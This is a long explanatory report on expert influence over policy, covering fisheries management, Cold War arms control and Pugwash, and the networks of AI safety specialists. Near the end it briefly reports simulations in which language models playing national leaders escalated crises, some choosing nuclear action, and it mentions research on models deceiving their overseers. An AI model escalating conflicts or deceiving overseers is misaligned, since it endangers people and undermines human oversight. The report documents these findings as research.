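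NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026) described the same advice as an 11 percent cut. Both descriptions can be right if the 11 percent is measured against the catch expected in 2026. That catch would be about 397,000 tonnes, a third more than the limit four governments had agreed and more than twice the original advice.

It is hard to persuade a minister to accept a recommended catch that falls by 70 percent and then doubles, much as it was with the shifting ozone estimates of the early 1980s. One remedy is to agree in advance on a formula that turns the stock estimate into a catch limit and smooths out the jumps. Some of the governments that manage Atlantic mackerel have asked ICES to test such formulas, but ICES's *Joint request HCRs Atlantic mackerel* notes that the work could not change its main advice for 2027 because not all of those governments had joined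 the request.

### Northern cod

ICES has many governments as clients, and no single one can dismiss its scientists. Canada's fisheries scientists, by contrast, came to work for a single government. Until the 1970s, a politically independent Fisheries Research Board did most of the country's fisheries science. Two official reviews recommended moving its laboratories into government because the board cared more about research projects than about the repeated measurements that managers needed. From 1979, the Department of Fisheries and Oceans both studied the fish and managed the fishery.

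The department's most important stock was the northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador, once among the richest in the world. In 1986 George Winters, one of the department's senior scientists, argued that the department had overestimated this stock since 1977 by relying too heavily on trawlers' catch rates. Trawler crews look for dense shoals, so their catches can stay high while the stock shrinks. University researchers working for inshore fishermen, whose catches had collapsed, reached a similar conclusion, and the department dismissed their report as pseudoscience.

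Yet Hutchings, Walters and Haedrich report in *Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?* that the department's scientific committee had come to much the same view by that November. The committee found that safe catches since 1977 would have been 30 to 70 percent lower than those it had advised, but in the same document it repeated the forecast that the stock was growing. That autumn's survey produced an extremely high count. Cod cannot multiply that fast in a single year, but the figure went into the next assessment and made the trawler data look right.

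In 1988 the department adopted a "50% rule" to phase in cuts, because the industry had complained that sudden ones were disruptive. For 1991 the scientific committee listed three possible limits: 100,000 tonnes, which matched the department's own conservation target, 150,000 or 170,000. It also advised that the limit did not need to come down to the target that year, so the lowest figure was ruled out before industry and officials discussed the options. The minister chose 190,000 tonnes.

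The minister therefore only partly overruled the scientists. He exceeded the highest of the three options by 12 percent, but the scientific committee had already steered him away from the safest one. The scientists with doubts had lost the argument years earlier inside the department, where hardly anyone could see it.

*Unnatural Disaster* (Brubaker, 2000), a history that blames politics for the collapse of northern cod, opens on 2 July 1992, when Canada's fisheries minister banned fishing for it. The spawning stock had fallen nearly a hundredfold. The government expected the ban to last two years and published a graph showing the spawning stock growing more than sixfold in that time. That would have required growth of 126 to 200 percent a year, while estimates of growth in the scientific literature ranged from 9 to 19 percent.

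In 1997 Jeffrey Hutchings, Carl Walters and Richard Haedrich, from three Canadian universities, argued that the department's demand for an official consensus had suppressed uncertainty, and that officials had kept controlling the message after the collapse. In 1995 a government scientist told a newspaper that the cause of the collapse was "simply overfishing". The department reprimanded him in writing, although his statement was consistent with peer-reviewed work he had co-written. That year officials also removed a public report's statement that seals and the environment were unlikely to explain the deaths of cod in the Gulf of St Lawrence.

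William Doubleday, the department's head of science, answered the charges in the journal and before Parliament (Standing Committee on Fisheries and Oceans, *Evidence*, 1997). He said Hutchings and colleagues had quoted selectively and that the Gulf report clearly blamed overfishing. If so, the missing sentence matters less than they implied. The reprimand is harder to dismiss because they quote the letter.

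The Harris Report, an independent review in 1990, blamed weak science for the trouble. Chisholm, in a study of the collapse, agrees that the science was weak but argues that politicians exploited its weakness for social and economic ends. The two explanations are compatible, since officials can choose the estimate they prefer when the estimates are uncertain.

Canada changed the system after the ban. In 1993 the department opened its assessment meetings to fishermen and university scientists, and the government created an arm's-length council that gave its conservation advice to the minister and the public at the same time. But according to Hakai Magazine, scientists have since made the same complaint about political influence on the department, this time over salmon farming, which it is supposed to promote while also protecting wild salmon.

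### Bluefin tuna

Japanese buyers pay high prices for Atlantic bluefin tuna, which governments manage through the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas. For 2007, the commission's scientists advised a catch of no more than about 15,000 tonnes in the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean. Governments set the limit at 29,500 tonnes, and the scientists estimated that boats caught about 60,000. In 2008, an independent review ordered by the commission reported that its management of bluefin was widely regarded as an international disgrace.

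In 2009 Monaco proposed banning international trade in the tuna under CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species. A ban would have cut off the Japanese market. That November, four months before CITES was due to vote, the tuna commission reduced the 2010 limit to 13,500 tonnes, within the range its scientists had advised. CITES members rejected Monaco's proposal, but governments kept the tuna limit near that level for several years.

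They also started to enforce it by shortening the season for the big net vessels, putting observers on board, cutting the number of boats and requiring documents that followed each catch to market. The stock grew, and by 2020 the limit had reached 36,000 tonnes. In 2021 the International Union for Conservation of Nature moved the species from "endangered" to "least concern". In 2022 the commission adopted the kind of formula that the mackerel countries still lack.

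The scientists had given much the same warning for years before anyone heeded it. That changed because the fleet now risked losing its main market. The timing fits that explanation well, though the review had also embarrassed governments. Strong generations of young tuna that hatched during the 2000s also contributed to the recovery, but nobody knows exactly how much.

### Whaling

Peterson (1992), in *Whalers, cetologists, environmentalists, and the international management of whaling*, found that cetologists, the scientists who study whales, shaped particular policies only in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Whaling industry managers had more influence than they did before then, and environmentalists had more afterwards.

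The International Whaling Commission began work in 1949 with an Antarctic limit of 16,000 "blue whale units", a measure based on oil. One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. Three scientists had guessed the 16,000 limit. *The Effectiveness of the International Whaling Commission* (Andresen, 1993) quotes one of them, who recalled that the others preferred 16,000 to 15,000 or 20,000 because "it looked more reliable".

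During the 1950s most of the commission's scientists came to think the catch limit was too high, but they could not say by how much, and governments left it alone. In the early 1960s they proposed specific cuts, which governments at first rejected. By 1965 whalers were catching about 4,500 units.

The International Whaling Commission asked three population experts from countries that did not hunt whales in the Antarctic to analyse the stocks. Ray Gambell, the commission's secretary, writes in *International Management of Whales and Whaling* (1993) that the whaling countries would not accept the cut that the evidence called for in the 1963/64 season, and that the other countries were unwilling to vote for a much higher limit. In 1965 governments agreed to bring the limit below the sustainable yield within three years, and they did so in 1967.

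The experts' independence and mathematics probably helped, but so did the state of the industry. When the cuts came, the remaining fleets could no longer fill even their reduced quotas, and by the end of the decade only Japan and the Soviet Union were still whaling in the Antarctic.

Countries with no whaling industry then joined the commission, and environmental groups won over many governments. In 1982 the commission voted to set commercial catches at zero from 1986, pending a review of the stocks. Andresen could not say whether the science supported the decision, because the two camps had blurred the line between science and policy. A later chapter, *Science and policy in the International Whaling Commission* (2019), says the environmental movement had "hijacked" the commission.

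The commission's 100-strong Scientific Committee spent years on a formula for safe catches in case hunting resumed. The formula would ban hunting of any population below 54 percent of its original size and let populations grow to more than 70 percent. The committee backed it unanimously, but the commission declined to adopt it at Kyoto in 1993, and the committee's chair, Philip Hammond, resigned. In his letter, he wrote that the commission had treated unanimous recommendations "with contempt", according to The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'*. Britain's fisheries minister told Parliament that all his key objectives had been reached, the first of which was to keep the ban (Hansard, 1993).

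In a letter to The Independent, *Politics and science in the whaling debate*, a reader replied that nobody outside the committee had yet shown that its simulations were right. That was a fair point about the formula, but probably not why governments refused to adopt it. Many opposed killing any whales, and no stock estimate could settle that disagreement. Hammond accepted that the whaling ban was a separate question, and pointed out that adopting the formula would not have lifted it.

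The committee also passes Haas's test for telling experts from interest groups, since it followed the evidence to a conclusion that suited the whalers, whom it had spent the 1960s trying to restrain. The commission provisionally accepted the formula in May 1994, according to Animal People's *Whales for missiles* (1994). The commission has never used the formula to allow commercial hunting.

### Why good advice was not enough

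Fisheries are evidence against several predictions of the theory of expert influence. A catch figure in tonnes is about as usable as advice can be, yet governments have regularly exceeded it. The whale scientists were unanimous and were still overruled. Access to policymakers didn't save the cod, because the scientists with the best access worked for the department whose policy they needed to criticise. A comparison of ICES with the Canadian department suggests that independence made the advice more honest, but it did not make governments follow the advice.

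The main difference between the cases where scientists' advice was followed and those where it was overruled is who would have lost money by following it, and how soon. Andresen proposes that an international body's effectiveness depends mostly on how far its members' interests conflict, and less on its procedures and skills. In cod, mackerel and early whaling, fleets would have lost income within months, and politicians answered to those fleets. None of the fleets had a substitute to sell, unlike DuPont, which had one when it gave up CFCs. Mackerel adds another difficulty, because a country that cuts its catch alone mostly leaves more fish for its neighbours.

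An expert body can therefore be permanent and well regarded, and give good advice for decades, without controlling what happens. ICES has monitored and assessed stocks and set standards throughout the mackerel dispute, but it has had no power to bind anyone.

Overruled advice can still be useful. Peterson thinks the whale scientists had enough standing to rule out the most extreme policies, the most destructive in the 1940s and 1950s and the most protective later. When the tuna commission finally wanted to act, scientists had already given it a number to aim for.

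### Going around governments

If ministers won't follow the advice, scientists and campaigners can try to persuade the people who buy the fish. The best-known attempt is the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), which the conservation group WWF and the food company Unilever founded in 1997. A fishery that wants the MSC's blue label pays independent assessors to judge the health of its stock, its effect on other sea life and how well it is managed.

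In 2012 Nicolás Gutiérrez and colleagues compared 45 certified stocks with 179 others. Of the certified stocks, 74 percent were above the size that gives the maximum sustainable yield, compared with 44 percent of the rest. But well-run fisheries are more likely to apply for certification, and badly depleted stocks are not eligible, so the gap would largely exist even if certification changed nothing.

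Cases where a fishery had to change are more persuasive. Haddock from Rockall, west of Scotland, regained the label in September 2026 after reforms to monitoring, fleet management and the protection of vulnerable habitats.

Mackerel shows the limits of market pressure. The fishery lost its sustainability certificate in 2019 because of overfishing, according to World Fishing's *ICES recommends huge quota cuts to Northeast Atlantic mackerel, blue whiting*, but governments kept exceeding the scientific advice for years. In autumn 2025 a representative of seafood buyers warned that many companies might look elsewhere unless governments agreed on shares of the catch within six months. Four governments reached an agreement, but without the EU, Greenland or Russia and with a total catch far above the advice. A year later supermarkets were still asking for a lasting solution (Sturgeon, 2026, *Retailers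 Warn Europe's Fishing Industry to Stop Overfishing*).

The MSC label can reward one fleet for fishing responsibly, but protecting a shared stock requires every fleet to do so. The MSC relies on ICES for evidence and on governments to fix the problem, so it responded to the 2025 advice by calling on governments to agree on quotas.

Other scientists have gone directly to the companies. In 2015, researchers at the Stockholm Resilience Centre estimated that thirteen corporations controlled 11 to 16 percent of the world's marine catch, and reasoned that changing a few of them might change the industry. In 2016 the researchers brought several of the companies' chief executives together, which led to Seafood Business for Ocean Stewardship, a group of about ten of the largest seafood companies. Its members have promised to remove illegal fishing and forced labour from their operations and to use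 fewer antibiotics in fish farming.

The scientists gained regular meetings with people who can change a company's practice without a vote, which ICES does not have. It is much harder to tell whether this has left more fish in the sea. Most of the published evidence comes from the companies and the researchers who helped start the group, and the promises deal mainly with illegal fishing, labour and farming. Overfishing of mackerel is mostly legal, because the boats keep to quotas that their own governments set.

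## What did arms control experts achieve when rival governments were not cooperating?

American and Soviet scientists who wanted to limit nuclear weapons during the Cold War faced problems that ozone and fisheries scientists did not. Their governments were preparing to destroy each other's cities. Many important facts, such as how well a missile worked, were secret, and each side had good reason to suspect that the other's scientists spoke for their government.

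American experts worked out a case for limiting missile defences before either the US or Soviet government wanted such limits, and they persuaded some influential Soviet scientists. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which followed the experts' reasoning. But the treaty did little to slow the arms race, and Soviet leaders may have had their own reasons to sign it.

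### How an idea became a treaty

In *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), Emanuel Adler argues that experts on nuclear strategy had unusual influence because the superpowers had never fought a nuclear war. Leaders could not learn from experience, so they relied on theories and models from a fairly small group of Americans. The group included RAND Corporation strategists and physicists who had worked in wartime weapons laboratories. One of its main theorists, the economist Thomas Schelling, treated the rivalry as a game that both sides could lose, so even enemies could gain by limiting the weapons most likely to start a war. Unlike the peace movement, which wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, the arms controllers accepted that both sides would keep them.

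Missile defence was the least obvious application, because a shield sounds harmless. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and a shield that can stop 200. If one side fires everything, 800 get through, so the shield hardly matters. But if a side strikes first and destroys 800 of its enemy's warheads on the ground, its shield can stop the remaining 200. In a crisis, each government would have a reason to strike first, and in calmer times each would build more warheads to overwhelm the other's shield.

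The experts then took their ideas into government. Jerome Wiesner directed the staff of a 1957 study of how to protect Americans in a nuclear war, and became convinced that such protection was not really feasible. He later sat on President Eisenhower's science advisory committee. Most senior officers found the new theories odd. In Adler's account, the American government still chose them as the basis for negotiations, they spread to the Soviet Union, and the ABM Treaty embodied them. The treaty allowed each side two defended sites, later reduced to one, so neither could protect its whole territory.

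Adler compares the process to evolution, in which experts produce ideas and politicians select which ones survive, so governments keep most of the power. He also found that the arms controllers were several factions that shared some views and rivals. This weakens the prediction that only close-knit networks last. These experts seem to have needed agreement on a few proposals more than a common culture.

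### What Pugwash changed

The Pugwash conferences were one way the argument reached Moscow. They began in 1957, two years after Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto on the danger of nuclear war. The Canadian-American businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for the first one. Participants attended as individuals, and the meetings were mostly off the record. Rethinking Security (2025), in a favourable account, describes the conferences as a channel to the highest levels of government.

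The most careful short assessment is Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2022), which draws heavily on the political scientist Matthew Evangelista's research in Soviet archives. It examines how well Pugwash supports each claim proponents make about unofficial talks between rival countries, known as Track II diplomacy.

| Claim about Pugwash | Evidence, in Rani's view | Reason |
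|---|---|---|
| It produced new ideas | None | Americans had already developed the case against missile defence |
| It changed participants' minds | Strong | The head of the Soviet delegation became more sympathetic during 1964 |
| Their minds would not have changed otherwise | Weak | Some Soviet citizens reached the same view by reading and thinking |
| Its ideas influenced governments | Weak | Scientists knew Soviet leaders, but few records show what they told them |
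| Governments used it to share military plans | None | Official negotiators dealt with those |
| It built trust between scientists | Strong | Friendships from the conferences led to many smaller meetings |
| It advanced solutions that both sides could accept | Weak | Both sides signed, but the treaty had little direct effect on the arms race |

The smaller meetings probably mattered more than the conferences. The physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov, who headed the Soviet delegation, was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but changed his mind after informal talks with Americans that year. But when Pugwash began, Soviet and American scientists had almost no other chance to discuss security, and without Pugwash they would not have known each other well enough to meet informally. This supports Cross's argument that networks build their influence in quiet or hostile years. The network took seven years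 to persuade Millionshchikov, and another eight passed before the treaty.

The Soviet government watched the talks closely. At a 1967 conference, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defence and a Soviet military official argued against them, which caught the leadership's attention. Evangelista suggests that one Soviet delegate, a KGB agent, could have reported directly to the leadership. Moscow had hoped to use Pugwash for propaganda, but its surveillance may have helped the American argument reach Soviet leaders.

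Much of the evidence for Pugwash's influence comes from people with a stake in Pugwash. Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb* cites Millionshchikov's 1972 statement that governments had used Pugwash proposals in working out several treaties. That same year, he wrote a report on Pugwash's first 15 years to justify continued government support, according to Evangelista's introduction to Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), *Article Review Forum No. 852*. Lodovica Clavarino adds that Joseph Rotblat, a co-founder of Pugwash, wrote many of the works about it. The conferences were also private, which helped the scientists speak freely but makes their influence hard to prove. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, lists this privacy among the obstacles to research.

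### Did governments need the experts?

Soviet leaders wanted an arms agreement with the United States. They may also have decided by then that missile defence would not work, in which case they gave up almost nothing by signing. Evangelista thinks some of them were still optimistic about the technology, so the scientists' warnings were decisive. Rani considers the two explanations about equally likely. Even if some leaders were still optimistic, they might have been persuaded by American officials, who made the same argument as the scientists before and during the negotiations.

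Rani still counts Pugwash as a big success for unofficial diplomacy, which seems too generous if the treaty had an even chance of happening without it. Rani is more convincing on the conditions that helped. The Soviet scientists had good access to their leaders, the two groups met often enough to trust each other, and the leaders already had other reasons to want a deal.

Governments also tried to control the experts. The Chinese government directed its Pugwash delegation to serve the state's interest, breaking the rule that scientists attend as individuals. Some American participants kept in close touch with the White House, which made them more credible to their Soviet counterparts. But in the early 1960s the State Department barred some government advisers from holding separate meetings with Soviet scientists under Pugwash's auspices. American critics called Pugwash a Communist front.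 Pugwash could not easily have kept both its access to governments and its independence from them.

The same expertise also served the arms build-up. More than 20 physicists from MIT joined Project Charles, which concluded that the United States could and should build defences against Soviet bombers. At RAND, Albert Wohlstetter's studies of how easily an enemy could destroy American bombers and missiles made strategists obsessed with vulnerability. Arms controllers used this vulnerability to argue for restraint, but others could use it to ask for more weapons. A doctoral student who commented on Rani's study pointed to researchers who argue that many American policymakers never accepted nuclear parity and kept looking for an advantage.

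After the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972, the American nuclear stockpile grew and then shrank slightly, while the Soviet stockpile kept growing fast. Rani doubts that the Soviet stockpile would have grown much faster without the treaty, and thinks neither country was about to build a large missile shield. The treaty's main benefit was probably diplomatic, because it was part of the first arms control agreement between the two countries and made later talks easier. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

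### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, meaning long-range weapons ready for use. On a podcast for arms control specialists, Lewis and Stein (2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked about a successor.

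The talks had not started when the six months ended. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

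*Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks. They also reaffirmed Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 declaration that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The title of the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) suggests that specialists have little trust in such declarations.

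Expert groups can still do a good deal of the monitoring. The Federation of American Scientists, which physicists founded in 1945, publishes estimates of every country's nuclear arsenal based on government documents, satellite photographs and news reports. In 2021, Jeffrey Lewis and colleagues used commercial satellite photographs to find about 120 missile silos under construction in the Chinese desert. Pugwash and other unofficial groups still meet, which helps keep arms control under discussion while official talks are stalled.

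A photograph of a silo does not show how many warheads the missile inside carries. New START let the United States and Russia inspect each other's bases up to 18 times a year to count them. Those inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. The two governments had therefore lost their best check on warhead numbers well before the treaty's limits expired.

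Private experts have occasionally worked in a rival country. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismometers near the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. The project showed that American scientists could monitor a complete test ban from Soviet soil, at a time when the Reagan administration opposed one. It depended on Gorbachev's government wanting the scientists there.

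American and Russian scientists also supported joint nuclear security programmes in the 1990s, but many of these faltered, according to *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a thesis from American University. It notes that people often blame high-level politics and changing national interests for this.

### What AI scholars take from the case

Many people who study AI governance look to nuclear history for guidance. Maas, in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019), draws three lessons for military AI:

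1. Norms against a weapon can slow its spread once institutions support them.
2. Organised epistemic communities can set arms control in motion.
3. Many military AI systems will remain prone to what sociologists call normal accidents, failures that complex systems produce even when everyone does their job. Promises of "meaningful human control" are therefore largely inadequate.

Maas draws on Adler's work, and the ABM case only partly supports the second lesson. The American experts had an idea ready when governments wanted one, but they were already advising their government, and their Soviet counterparts could reach the Soviet leadership. Experts without such access might have developed the same idea and had no effect.

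In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue that diplomats do not yet understand the dangers of military AI well enough to negotiate limits, so AI researchers should take a leading role in the technical work. Both work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. They cite a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A 2025 study found similar behaviour in 12 newer models. Diplomats would probably not have discovered this behaviour without researchers.

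Fujimoto and Benz are less persuasive when they say that nuclear arms control has demonstrably made war less likely. It is very hard to show why a war did not happen, and the ABM Treaty's direct effect seems to have been small. They admit that the nuclear comparison is imperfect, and they chose it partly because AI researchers already know it.

Fujimoto and Benz are more careful about verification. A 1987 treaty banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but allowed another, the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. Experts built a detector that could tell them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Nobody has an equivalent for AI. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings, but not reliably enough to produce evidence that experts on both sides would accept. Fujimoto and Benz also repeat three differences that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison set out in 2023. Companies lead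 the development of AI, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. AI is digital and doesn't need the large physical plants that nuclear weapons do. It also changes much faster than negotiators can work.

Pugwash took 15 years to get from its first conference to the ABM Treaty, and that pace is a serious problem for anyone who wants to copy it for AI. Chinese and Western AI scientists already hold unofficial talks, but Fujimoto and Benz concede that it may be too early for AI arms control. For now they suggest confidence-building measures, in which countries tell each other more about their military AI without agreeing to limits.

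Critics mainly object that AI is not a weapon. CNAS's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) compares it to electricity or the internal combustion engine, as a technology with many civilian uses. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) concludes that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible, but that countries might agree to limit particular uses. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) notes that people are reviving the nuclear model for AI just after several nuclear treaties have collapsed.

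*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, argues that comparing AI with nuclear weapons can be useful even where the two differ. Many of the lessons in those works are warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as a way to lock in American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, expect rivals to take the same view of any AI agreement that preserves one country's lead.

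Boudreaux and colleagues also think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what "AI stability" means. American arms controllers supplied such an idea for nuclear weapons in the 1950s and 1960s, when neither the American nor the Soviet government was ready to act on it. AI researchers could try to do the same without waiting for governments, although the nuclear case suggests that a government would then have to adopt the idea.

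## Who are the AI safety experts, and do they form one community?

Specialists in the dangers of advanced AI belong to several networks, each with its own hosts and funders. A few people belong to most of them, above all the Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio. Researchers who worry mainly about catastrophe, such as AI that escapes human control or helps someone build a biological weapon, come close to being an epistemic community in Haas's sense. The wider group that advises governments does not, because its members disagree about what makes AI dangerous and what would count as proof.

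### Two official assessments

At the Bletchley Park summit in England in November 2023, governments asked for a shared account of what advanced AI can do and how dangerous it is. The British government commissioned the resulting International AI Safety Report and runs its secretariat from the UK AI Security Institute, according to the report's official release (International AI Safety Report, 2026). Mila, the Montreal research institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, also supplies staff. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February, with contributions from more than 100 experts.

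Twenty-nine countries, including China, each nominated an adviser, as did the EU, the OECD and the UN. The United States declined to back the report. Advisers comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what to publish. That gives them more freedom than IPCC authors have, although they have also agreed not to recommend policies.

The contributors disagree more than one might expect. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who thinks such fears are misplaced. Narayanan's frequent co-author Sayash Kapoor was in the writing group. Their involvement makes it harder to dismiss the report as campaigning. But the report carries a disclaimer that its text may not represent any individual contributor's views, so the long list of names is not evidence of consensus.

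The UN General Assembly created a separate body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, must disclose conflicts of interest, and write one report a year on the opportunities and risks of non-military AI. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the UN's *FAQ*.

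In February 2026 the United States forced a vote on appointments to the UN's artificial intelligence panel. The General Assembly approved them by 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The Inquirer reported another objection, that authoritarian governments might influence such bodies. Ukraine abstained because the Russian member is a manager at a state-owned bank. Two American professors, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, joined the panel despite their government's opposition.

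The UN's *Panel Members* also lists employees of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. They know the industry from the inside, but their employers sell the technology that the panel assesses. These few company researchers come from different specialities, so they cannot check one another's claims as easily as the engineers on the ozone technology panel could.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the Assembly appointed its members. The panel warns that current safeguards cannot keep up with the growth of AI's capabilities. The report covers seven areas, including jobs, human rights and child safety. Bengio, who chairs the panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, said in a statement that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic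 harm (quoted in Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). The UN does not review or approve the findings, which helps explain why the panel moved so much faster than the IPCC.

The two assessments now cover different parts of the subject. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition of their report to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped the sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, and they expect other bodies, including the UN panel, to cover those topics. This division probably makes each report more useful, but it also keeps catastrophic-risk specialists somewhat separate from people who study other harms.

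### Government testers and private diplomacy

Government AI safety institutes formed their own network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. LaRivee (*AI safety concerns transcend borders*, 2024) advised the network to stick to technical questions and asked whether it should one day invite China. The network has kept to technical work, dropped the word "safety" from its name in December 2025, and still has no Chinese member. The UK government now coordinates it.

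The United States has stayed in this network, though it rejected both assessments. Its institute hosted the December 2025 meeting, and NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses it, promised to keep advocating for "U.S. interests" there. In July 2026 members finished their first joint guidance for outside testers, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance explains how to choose a test that fits the question, record settings so that others can compare results, and get a model to show the most it can do. The Americans have therefore been willing to work on measurement while rejecting the bodies that interpret the results.

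China has a counterpart to the institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in Paris in February 2025. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, interviewed dozens of people about it and concluded that well-connected experts, more than officials, had pushed it into existence. Their leading figures were:

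- Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner.
- Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet.
- Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs.
- Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

These experts had signed international statements on AI risk and attended meetings abroad. After Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in 2023, several groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed to become China's equivalent. The association that emerged is a coalition of universities and state research centres, and its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University. In June 2025 its main job was to represent China in international discussions. It did no testing of its own, although some members tested models separately.

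Singer and colleagues see the association as a victory for the experts, but they also think the government supported it largely to gain a seat in international talks. Both can be true, just as Pugwash changed some Soviet scientists' minds regardless of what the Soviet government wanted from it.

The closest AI equivalent to Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, convened by Bengio, Yao, the British computer scientist Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. Chinese and Western scientists have met in Oxford, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai since 2023 and issued joint statements. Hinton attended the July 2025 Shanghai meeting on AI deception, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*. A participant quoted in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) claimed that many governments, including China's,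 had used the statements in making policy. This claim comes from the organisers' own announcement, so it has the same weakness as much of the evidence about Pugwash.

### Evaluators and company staff

Some of the best-known technical work comes from outside governments and universities. METR, a Californian non-profit, measures how long and complex a task AI systems can complete by themselves. Apollo Research, in London, tests whether models deceive the people using or overseeing them. Charlotte Stix, an Apollo researcher, was in the writing group for the 2026 International AI Safety Report. These organisations can do little without cooperation from the companies whose models they test.

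The companies also employ many safety researchers, who see unreleased models that outsiders cannot, but their employers decide what they may share. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. Researchers at rival companies may therefore share a profession but have no right to check one another's work.

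### Who pays

| Network | Who convenes it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | British government, with Bengio as chair | Mainly the British government, with staff from Mila |
| UN panel | UN General Assembly | Existing UN budgets and voluntary donations |
| Institute network | Nine governments and the EU | Those governments and the EU |
| Chinese association | Chinese universities and state research centres | Unclear, though its main members are state-backed |
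| International Dialogues | Senior scientists, through the non-profit Safe AI Forum | Foundations |
| Independent evaluators | The organisations themselves | Donations and contracts |
| Company safety teams | Employers | Employers |

Funding for AI safety work varies enormously. In 2023 Britain put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became its institute. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, which pays for independent research, has a little over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. According to the Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, the foundation gave the International Dialogues $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. These figures cover different periods and only part of the field, and companies rarely publish what they spend on their own safety staff, which may well be the largest sum. Still,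 the figures suggest that philanthropists could easily pay for scientists to meet but would find it much harder to replace a government testing laboratory.

Private money has its own risks. The AI Safety Fund began in October 2023 with a neutral administrator, the Meridian Institute, which announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, then took over running the fund, so it now manages money for research on its members' products.

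In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to AI safety through the FTX Future Fund, which dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt that year. The field kept growing, which is evidence of its resilience, though public interest in AI rose sharply at the same time and must have helped attract new donors.

### How the field formed

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied the people behind much of this work in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, which the journal *First Monday* published in 2024. They wanted to know how the community develops and maintains itself, and looked at four places where it does so:

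1. Web forums and career advice.
2. Forecasts of when AI will reach particular abilities.
3. Safety research papers.
4. Competitions that offer prizes for ideas.

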